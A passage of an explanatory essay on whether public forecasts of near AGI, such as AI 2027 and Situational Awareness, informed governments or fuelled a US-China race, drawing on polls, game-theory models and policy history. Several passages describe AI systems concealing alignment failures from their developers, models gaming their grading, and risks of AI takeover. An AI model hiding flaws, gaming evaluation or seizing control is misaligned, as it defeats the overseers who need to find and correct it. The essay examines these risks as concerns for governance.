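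The figures resemble Lifland's actual forecast, which had a median of 2030 and at least a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2050. His colleagues gave other dates for the same milestone:

| Forecaster in April 2025 | Median for a superhuman coder | Wrote the scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2028 | Yes |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | No |
| Lifland | 2030 | Yes |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting firm | 2033 | No |

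Every AI 2027 author thought the most likely year for the milestone was about 2027 and gave it at least a roughly 20% chance of arriving by then, with Kokotajlo at nearly 50%. The firm's forecast was the furthest from the year in the title. Schwarz explained the disagreement on its behalf in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, while praising the other forecasts.

The long tail of late dates comes partly from unlikely events that would slow AI down. In their blog post, the authors gave the example of a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each assumed to have a 30% chance of happening. A writer who asks what will probably happen next leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one will probably happen. A story made only of likely events therefore moves faster than its authors expect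 the world to move.

Lifland pointed out that the same habit also makes a story too tame. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years, but a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome for each month will never include it. He thought they should perhaps have included more wild events, but this would have given critics more to laugh at.

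The authors disclosed their medians in a table near the top of the timelines forecast, and a YouTuber even teased them for adding so many caveats. But most of the caveats were in footnotes, fold-out boxes and supplements, while the year was in the title and the web address. The main text could also mislead a careful reader where it described AI going from research engineer to beyond all humans during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase evidently referred to how long the progress would take once it began, not to the year. In November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, the authors added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said the title had drawn more attention to the exact date than they had expected, although he thought many readers had rightly learned that AGI could come quickly.

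### A million visitors and the vice president

AI 2027 reached many more people than most writing about AI risk. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the authors' blog post, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo appeared on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times show, and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Team members gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI. Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

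*AI 2027* was close to the kind of "viral blast" that Karnofsky had warned against in 2023. It tested whether a story could convey both of his messages together, that AI is powerful and that it is dangerous, since a reader who reaches the race ending can hardly miss the danger.

Some critics thought the story failed that test. One argued on a forum that, whatever the authors intended, people took it as a recommendation, and as a warning about China more than about unsafe AI. The critic blamed the plot, in which the arms race drives nearly every decision and the theft of Agent-2 is a turning point. The critic also objected that Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings while American AI may be aligned, which makes being safe and beating China look like the same goal. In the slowdown ending, the president forces OpenBrain's American rivals to give up their computing power to it, which the critic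 thought read like a business plan for OpenAI. The critic suspected that rewriting the story to be entertaining had made it worse by distracting readers from the warning.

Others have made a similar charge against *Situational Awareness*. According to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, the guest thinks both that scenario and *AI 2027* "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help to bring it about by describing it.

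The critic's main evidence was an interview with Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo on a New York Times podcast, in an episode titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance later appeared on the same podcast and said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said that he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

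This shows that a reader in high office could finish the story and still see a pause mainly as helping China, but not that the story taught him to think so. Two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance warned world leaders in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also brought up the arms race with Douthat before the question about a pause. One defender of the scenario pointed out that American officials had treated most new technologies as contests with China for about a decade. This defender thought it immensely positive that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, and took his failure to dismiss it as a sign that he understood some of the danger. Both readings rely heavily on a few unprepared sentences. Vance's "I don't know" at least suggests that the story had not persuaded him of its main lesson, since he doubted a pause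 for the same reason that OpenBrain's executives give just before they lose control of the world.

### How the authors answered

The authors expected to be accused of disguising a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true. A footnote on the AI 2027 website says that some people do this, but that the authors "emphatically" were not and hoped the events would not happen. Beside the fork in the story, they wrote that slowing down was a better choice than racing, though they did not endorse everything that happens in either branch. One lesson in their summary is that an international race will lead developers to cut corners on safety.

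AI 2027 also portrays China less harshly than the critic implied. In the summer of 2027 the Chinese government, fearing it will lose, approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. After the leak in October, China joins India, Israel, Russia and European leaders in calling for a pause. The Americans refuse because they prefer to increase their lead.

But the slowdown ending supports part of the complaint. It goes well because the United States pools its computing power, stays ahead while it slows down, and makes a favourable deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. A minister could reasonably conclude that a country needs a large lead before it can be careful, as Aschenbrenner had argued. AI 2027 presented the American lead as a prediction, but several friendly critics doubted it. Max Harms thought China would not clearly fall behind, and the host of the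 YouTube channel AI Explained thought the scenario underestimated China's chance of catching up or overtaking.

Kokotajlo gave a different reason for worrying less about the race. In a discussion of his case against building AGI in secret, he wrote that he used to think announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. He had come to expect that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that the Chinese government would find out what American companies were doing whether or not the American public knew. He noted that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Somebody replied that American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviets did, so disclosure could still speed up slower companies and help them raise money.

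His argument was about companies announcing what their systems can do, and it applies less well to a popular story. DeepSeek or Google may already be working as fast as it can, so a forecast is unlikely to speed it up. A vice president, a general or an investor who has never taken AGI seriously could speed up a lot. Karnofsky was worried about these people, and a scenario with a million readers will reach many more of them than an announcement that only specialists understand.

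### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the same team with some changes of author. *AI 2040* is introduced as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments manage to delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander called it a wish list and a positive vision in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

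In the plan, the two governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and can verify each other's compliance. Companies in several countries keep building stronger AI slowly, while researchers spend about a decade on alignment and governments try to spread the benefits and the power widely. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Larsen said that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than the one year it might take on the present course. Life would still change very quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, mentions that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

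Lifland agreed with his interviewer that the 2025 slowdown ending was mostly a forecast of what governments would do, combined with some wishful thinking about alignment, while the new scenario was to be wishful about governments and realistic about alignment. When writing *AI 2027*, the authors could not work out how to get years of delay. The new scenario addresses that problem by assuming that governments behave as the authors hope they will.

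Plan A answers the charge that the authors were recommending a race, since it recommends the opposite at length. It also answers Vance more directly than *AI 2027* did. He had asked what would happen if China did not pause, and *AI 2027* offered only a treaty proposal that the Americans reject. Plan A proposes a deal that both sides can verify, which is at least the right kind of reply, whether or not it would work. In Plan A, the good outcome also no longer depends on one American company absorbing its rivals.

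It does less for people who read only the first story. *AI 2027* came out fifteen months earlier and, according to the same introduction, had millions of readers. It was also a disaster story, which is easier to pass on than a plan. In a forum thread titled *AI 2040*, one reader doubted that a document discussing ideas like "acausal trade" (cooperating with parties one can never contact) would persuade policymakers.

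An admiring reader of the announcement raised a more serious objection, about politics. The reader thought the authors were assuming that American leaders would accept the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, and had left out a frightened government's most likely response, which was to take over the AI companies. The reader also pointed out that politicians who do not believe in superintelligence have no reason to make a deal with China about it. They would have to be convinced that it is coming soon before Plan A could appeal to them, and Karnofsky had feared that telling them so would start them racing.

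## Do governments and the public need to be told that AGI may be near?

The arguments for openness so far have mostly been that warnings do little harm, because rivals already expect AGI and another warning will not speed them up much. The positive argument is that people cannot govern a change they have not heard about. This could hold even if a warning did speed somebody up.

In its strongest form, this argument from democratic preparedness rests on four claims. People are entitled to know about a decision that could take away their livelihoods, their say in government or their lives, even if experts would decide better without them. Institutions need years to write laws, hire people who understand AI and plan for lost jobs or new weapons, so a warning that comes only when AGI does is too late. If only a few executives and officials know what is happening, they will make the decisions alone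 and hold whatever power AGI brings. Outsiders also catch mistakes that insiders miss or have reasons to overlook.

These claims call for different kinds of openness. To prepare, a country needs forecasts, with the reasons for them and an honest account of the uncertainty. To catch safety failures, researchers need facts about particular systems, such as how a model behaved in testing. A company could publish forecasts regularly without revealing anything about its newest model.

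### The case against a secret AGI project

Daniel Kokotajlo focused on the facts about particular systems in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay he published with the AI Futures Project in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. The essay had been in his drafts for a year. He defined AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive job, and he thought there was a good chance that someone would train one by the end of the decade.

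Kokotajlo guessed that leading companies typically announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the delay to grow once a company had AGI, because its leaders would fear that the public would turn against them, that rivals would race harder and that the government might shut them down. Meanwhile, they would be using the system to build stronger ones. He thought secrecy would also become easier, because AI would do much of the research and fewer people would have to know.

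He expected the leaders to tell the White House anyway, even if they cared only about themselves. If they kept the president in the dark and an employee blew the whistle, the president might stop the project. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that China must not get it, he would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak.

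A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to dismiss. Kokotajlo listed some of the questions they would face. Whom should the AI obey if the company and the government disagree? Is it only pretending to have the goals its developers wanted? Should they spend time and money on retraining it so that people can follow its reasoning? During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued briefly and concluded that it was safe. Kokotajlo expected arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with more speculation and fewer calculations.

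He expected the small group to get it wrong because some alignment failures are concealed. After most failures, the system lets people find and fix the problem, but after some it tries to keep them from noticing. He thought hurried development would produce at least a few concealed failures, and that a single one could be catastrophic once a system was more capable than its makers and had access to everything. The most likely result, he wrote, was a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believed to be safe.

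Kokotajlo would worry even about a system that did what its makers wanted, because those few people could use it to take over the government. Less dramatically, they might ask it how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions. He used to think the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first, but he had come to believe that good people would be tempted too.

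The argument assumes that companies could keep AGI secret. Kokotajlo admitted that this might not be possible, for example if AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. Company leaders have since been less secretive than he feared, as Brockman's and Amodei's statements of September 2026 showed. But they chose what to say and when, and the public could not check their statements against unreleased models. Such statements make it less likely that nobody will hear about AGI, but they do little to address Kokotajlo's main worry, that too few people will be able to examine it.

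### What companies would have to publish

Kokotajlo was less confident in his remedies than in his account of the problem. He did not want companies to release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because terrorists could then run it. He suggested a middle course, which companies would adopt voluntarily and governments would back with rules:

- Chief executives would state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
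- Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results on every important measure of ability.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
- The company would publish a "safety case", its argument that it was not endangering the public, keep it up to date and invite comments.
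- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

He estimated that this would put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into examining the models and the safety cases. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would hear from a more representative range of people. He accepted that "various bad actors" would learn some things sooner, but thought executives and officials would exaggerate this drawback. He expected China to learn of AGI anyway, and he argued that a safety case does not help anybody build AI faster.

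In the comments on a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the commenter who feared that disclosure would help slower American companies argued that published scores could show rivals which lines of research work, and that rivals could train their models on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). The commenter also asked whether Kokotajlo simply accepted the risk of misuse, and pointed out that companies weren't giving even academics access to models without safety restrictions.

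Someone replied that the right comparison was between requiring every company to disclose and requiring none to. Disclosure would make the race closer, which would matter if companies with a comfortable lead spent more on safety, but it would also inform people outside the industry. They said insiders and investors basically knew what was happening, while everyone else could dismiss it as hype for lack of a credible source. They added that the company could monitor ten thousand researchers for misuse much more easily than the whole public.

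The commenter agreed that monitoring could work, especially if each researcher used the model sparingly and people read about one conversation in a thousand. But the commenter still thought disclosure might favour reckless companies, since a company that guards its secrets well may also take more care over safety, and saw a 2–20% chance that public pressure would on balance be bad for spending on safety. The commenter did not consider these points very strong, and was sympathetic to the view that transparency would probably increase that spending.

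The objection about rivals applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. Competitors can learn from a published score that something is possible, which may be all that a determined one needs. Giving researchers access carries some risk of distillation. A safety case reveals much less, so a government that feared a closer race could reasonably demand safety cases before scores.

Another reader doubted that openness would spread power. Whoever sets the goals of a superintelligence has the power, the reader argued, so telling the president would hand that power to the president. If a company tried to consult the public, the government would probably take over the process, and nobody knows a reliable way to combine the wishes of billions of people. When someone suggested pausing AI until researchers found one, the reader asked who would carry out the plan. The argument is a good reply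 to the claim that disclosure prevents a few people from gaining too much power. It does not affect the claim about safety, because an outside researcher can find a hidden flaw without power.

### Employees who wanted to warn

The proposal to let employees speak freely predated the essay. In June 2024, Kokotajlo was one of thirteen current and former employees of AI companies who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, TIME reported, and six signed anonymously. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

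The signatories wrote that companies knew much that others did not about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked. The companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments, none to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks were still legal to take.

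They asked the companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding financial benefits;
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

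According to Quartz, Kokotajlo had already refused OpenAI's confidentiality agreement and lost his equity in the company so that he could criticise it openly.

The signatories gave no date for AGI and did not claim that it was near, so somebody who expected it in 2060 could have signed. That is an advantage, because the case for protecting such employees does not depend on a forecast being right. But the letter would only help people give a warning. Officials and the public would still have to decide whether to believe it and what to do.

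### What officials did with the news

Some officials already expected AGI. Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office (*The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, published March 2025). According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade and was trying to convince anyone who would listen to take that seriously.

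Klein was frustrated that people told him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, then became vague when he asked what to do about it. He pointed out that the Biden administration had done very little to hold AI back and had asked companies only to share safety data. Buchanan replied that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He saw no contradiction in saying AGI was coming "pretty soon" without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

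He did tie two policies to this expectation. He said export controls on advanced chips were a robustly good thing that the government could do early to buy time. The administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute so that whoever came next would be better placed to manage the technology. Both are real preparations, but small compared with the change he predicted.

Forum readers disagreed about what this showed. One argued that the government could not have understood, because if it had believed the companies it would have nationalised or banned their work at once. Another replied that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know anything so complicated, though some people and teams inside it surely did. The second explanation fits Buchanan better, since he seems to have understood the forecast but was only one adviser in an administration about to leave office.

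AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a worse possibility, that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" about the harm AI already does, because the race seems to have a momentum of its own. The institute argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations enabled the race by using investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead. Export controls partly support this view, since they slow China without restraining anyone in the United States. But a government can regulate present uses of AI and plan for AGI at the same time, and some measures, such as independent testing, would help with both.

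The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than Buchanan. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the statement from his office, he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These measures resemble what Kokotajlo and the letter's signatories had asked for. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

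Burnham's statement is the clearest case here of a head of government linking new institutions to the possibility that time is short, though the committee and diplomatic plan do not yet restrict anyone. In the United States, the same possibility has been an argument for moving quickly. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that President Trump was resisting a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

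### What the public expected, and how much it cared

Americans already thought advanced AI was near well before the warnings of 2024 and 2025. In a survey from about 2018, reported in the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, they gave a 50% chance that it would exist by 2026, a much earlier date than experts gave at the time. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 49% of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

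People give later dates when asked more concrete questions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared the general public with AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, 80% of the time? | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
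| If a majority of the panel ever agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that be? | Not reported | 2050 | 2047 |

The figures are median forecasts. It is odd to expect expert-level AI by about 2027 but not AI that can do a day's programming until 2037. Different people answered the two surveys, but the gap suggests that many of those who say "soon" do not have a definite forecast. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. A poll by Public First found that 44% did not know that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. These people may have heard, perhaps from films, that AI will soon be as clever as humans, without hearing that particular companies are working towards it now.

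The experts' own forecasts may be too cautious. They expected AI's time horizon at the same 80% success rate to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By that autumn, a member of the public who expected AGI within a few years was closer to company leaders' statements than the median expert was.

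Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Associated Press poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

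But public worry about AI has not made it a leading election issue. Days before the midterm elections of November 2026, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a poll in which 35% of adults named AI among the issues most important to their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran. In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

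Data centres provoked a sharper political reaction than AGI did. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of voters disliked officials who supported building data centres in their area and only 8% liked them. People can see a data centre and may blame it for their electricity bills. A county ban on data centres might slow AI a little, but it would not require anyone to check whether a model is safe, so it is a poor substitute for the preparation promised in the democratic argument.

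The polls therefore support only part of that argument. The public would back a government that prepared, including one that required independent checks on AI companies. But for years many people believed advanced AI was coming soon, and this produced little pressure for any particular policy. It is also hard to say how much of the public's worry came from the warnings, since people were using chatbots and reading about lost jobs in the same years.

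### Too little time, too little understanding, too much certainty

*AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, December 2022) argued that openness makes least sense when AGI is closest. It gave a 70% chance that, if AGI arrives before 2030, national governments will be too slow to adopt strong measures, such as forcing companies to cut their best models off from the internet during training. It argued that politicians act only when voters care, and that changing public opinion would probably take more than seven years. Meanwhile, publicity might draw governments into the race, for much the same reason that Karnofsky gave a month later. The post concluded that people who expected AGI early should concentrate on the companies and a small number of researchers. It gave 60% to the claim that avoiding publicity was comparatively more promising on short timelines.

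Public opinion has moved faster than that. Less than four years later, large majorities wanted rules. The post also limited its advice to a time when governments knew little about AGI, and said that once people were discussing it, talking about accidents was likely to be a good strategy. People have been discussing it since at least 2025. The post's point about slow governments has held up better, as Burnham's plans for 2027 show. But slow legislation is a reason to warn earlier, and to prefer measures that need no new law. A company could publish a safety case next month, and a government could begin by asking for one.

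Warnings may also lead to bad policy, as Karnofsky had feared, if they draw attention to AI without explaining the danger. Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, gave a warning that did explain it at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He explained that training rewards models for scoring well, not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A listener who follows that reasoning can see why building AGI before a rival does would not solve the problem, but someone who catches only the headline learns just that AI is powerful and that three years are left.

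Christiano spoke of a high risk, but did not say that a takeover would happen by 2029. Listeners and interviewers easily miss such distinctions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal, but objected in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein had declared it imminent "with too much certainty". If a government treats a forecast date as certain, it may rush through measures that suit only that date, then stop listening when the year passes without incident.

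A commenter on simeon_c's post identified the same mistake among specialists, who quote a median year as shorthand for a range of possibilities and then argue as though AGI will come in that year. The commenter feared that this encourages risky plans that look good only to someone overconfident about the date, and recommended asking which strategies would help if AGI arrived in 2030, however likely that is. A reader of the Klein interview made a similar point despite being very sceptical that AGI was close. The reader thought any reasonable person should give at least a 10% chance to superintelligence by 2028, and that this was enough risk to justify decisive action.

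The best answer to the worry about certainty is that nobody has to believe in a particular year to prepare. Even the cautious experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Together, these imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A minister who heard only the panel's median year, 2050, could decide to leave preparation to a successor.

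## Did open talk of near AGI speed up the race?

Karnofsky feared that people who learned only that AGI was near would want their own side to build it first. In a December 2022 essay, Katja Grace used simple game-theory models to show when that reaction makes sense.

In the first game, two rivals each own ten units of wealth and choose whether to build an advanced technology. Building costs one unit. A side that builds alone takes the other's ten, for a gain of nine. If both build, neither can take the other's wealth, and each has wasted a unit. Grace called this an arms race, because building is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the second game, the "suicide race", both sides lose everything if either builds, so having a rival gives neither side a reason to build. In the third, there is a 50% chance of ruin if either side builds.

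| Chance that building ruins everyone | Build alone | Build while the rival builds | Abstain while the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 1 | −11 | −11 | −10 |

If both sides abstain, each gets 0.

Grace gave only these three cases, but her numbers extend easily to other risks. If the chance of ruin is p, a sole builder can expect 9 − 20p, and each of two builders −1 − 10p. A side that abstains while its rival builds loses its ten units either way, to the rival or to the catastrophe. The best choice then depends on p:

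- Below 0.45, a side should build whatever its rival does.
- Between 0.45 and 0.9, it should copy its rival.
- Above 0.9, it should never build.

Someone who has heard that AGI is near and valuable, but not that it is dangerous, has reason to race to build it. A warning that convinces them of the danger weakens that reason. Katja Grace thought that if AI is bad enough for whoever builds it, spreading good information might be most of the coordination the world needs, just as people don't need a treaty to keep them from eating sand.

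Listeners in the middle band accept that the risk is grave, but whether they build depends on what they expect the rival to do. If they put the chance of ruin at 50%, building becomes the better choice once they think the rival is more than 20% likely to build. A fairly weak rumour about China would be enough to convince them of that, so an author's claims about China can matter as much as the claims about AI.

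Grace stressed that she had made up the figures. In her games, extinction is no worse than defeat. If each side lost 100 units from extinction instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, but the upper one would stay at 90%, because abstaining doesn't stop the rival's machine from killing everyone.

These games also leave out safety work. In a more detailed model, Grace let each side divide its effort between safety and speed, with half of one side's safety work helping the other. She gave unaligned AGI a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even when the rival put all its effort into speed, the other side did best by putting all of its own into safety, because making the rival's AI safer was worth more than a chance of winning. She thought the models probably weren't very good, but were better than the intuitions that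 usually support racing.

### The commission that asked for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a national priority rating.

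Aschenbrenner had predicted a similar government project, so people quickly suspected a connection. After Larks (2024) shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, one member wrote that they had cried about it all day. This member thought that many important people had read Aschenbrenner, but that the background work predated him. Another said the AI safety movement had no right to be shocked, since it had told people throughout its existence that AGI was imminent and immensely powerful. Someone replied that much of the movement had argued for saying nothing, and that people notice for themselves that AGI is imminent and powerful once it starts to happen.

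A citation, a participant's testimony or the order of events could settle whether the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner.

The recommendation in the commission's summary has no citation, and its wording doesn't look like Aschenbrenner's. He used AGI to mean a system that could do the job of an AI researcher. The commissioners meant systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* pointed out that this definition contradicts itself. It also found other errors in the full document, such as a description of OpenAI as a model, a mistake that someone who had studied *Situational Awareness* closely would probably have avoided.

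One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, gave a different origin for the idea. He told Axios (2025) that he had proposed it himself, after urging his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. In the published excerpt he named no essay, and he said that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI. At a hearing on the recommendations, according to The Washington Times (2024), he said that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first. Aschenbrenner made the same argument at much greater length, but others had made it before him.

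The timing fits either explanation. The commissioners included material up to 11 October 2024, four months after the essay came out, so it could have reached them. But one of them, Jacob Helberg, had co-chaired a hearing on technological competition with China in February, before the essay was published, according to the agenda for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to militaries, so he had other reasons to take an interest.

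The best evidence for Aschenbrenner's influence is who read him. Fortune (2025) reported that policymakers and national security officials had passed the essay around, and that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had praised it online. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, recalled thinking that some general would read it and decide that it required action. But Fortune named no official who had acted on it. *Situational Awareness* probably made the commissioners' idea sound less eccentric in Washington, and may have done more, but nobody has shown that they got the idea from Aschenbrenner.

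If the commissioners did, they took only part of his argument. He wanted the United States to have a lead partly so that it would have time to pause and make its systems safe. One critic searched the commissioners' recommendations and found no mention of AI safety or alignment. When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he answered much as a player with a low p would, saying that there were definitely risks along the way but that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day.

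Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024), but this claim was just as poorly supported. According to Obsolete, the 793-page document mentions AGI only where it recommends racing for it, and offers no evidence that China was doing so.

### Who taught Washington to talk about winning?

Official talk of an AI race is older than *Situational Awareness*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates it from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. So the commission's Manhattan Project comparison had started with a company at least seven years earlier.

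Other companies found the idea useful too. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. According to the AI Now Institute, another group he chaired warned in 2022 that the country was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its position. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT and twenty months before Aschenbrenner's essay.

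Transformer's reporting was more awkward for people who had favoured discretion. It found that Open Philanthropy had funded two of the think tanks that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, and that some of the people behind the chip controls had overlapped at one of them. Jason Matheny, who worked on technology policy for the White House, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. After ChatGPT, some officials came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, so it had little motive to exaggerate the funder's role.

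If that account is right, the case for silence is flawed. Members of the community who would not warn the public were still talking to officials, and officials can start a race without the public's help. They also drew the competitive conclusion in private, where fewer critics could question it. Forum members disagreed about whether the chip controls made matters worse. One called them a declaration of hostility that only makes sense if a race is coming anyway. Ben Buchanan, who had helped make the policy, had defended them as a way to gain time.

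President Trump's officials still spoke of a race but changed what winning it meant. Their AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. By that definition, selling chips abroad was a way to win, whereas Aschenbrenner had wanted the technology closely guarded. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists the looser export controls and commercial deals among the ways policy departed from what he expected.

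Aaronson feared that people who wanted to speed up AI regardless of the consequences would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. They may have, but they had plenty of other material. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Lobbyists could make that argument without a 165-page essay.

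The case that *AI 2027* sped up the race is weaker, because the scenario appeared in April 2025, after the commission had reported and Trump had taken office and revoked Biden's order on AI. JD Vance expressed doubts about a pause after reading it, but he had already been warning against excessive regulation of AI.

### What Chinese readers were told

Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether publishing *Situational Awareness* might wake up the Chinese government. Aschenbrenner admitted that it was a hard trade-off, and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read it. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, agreed that more Americans would, but thought the essay could still start a race. If American officials adopted its view of AI as a weapon, he argued, Chinese officials would copy them.

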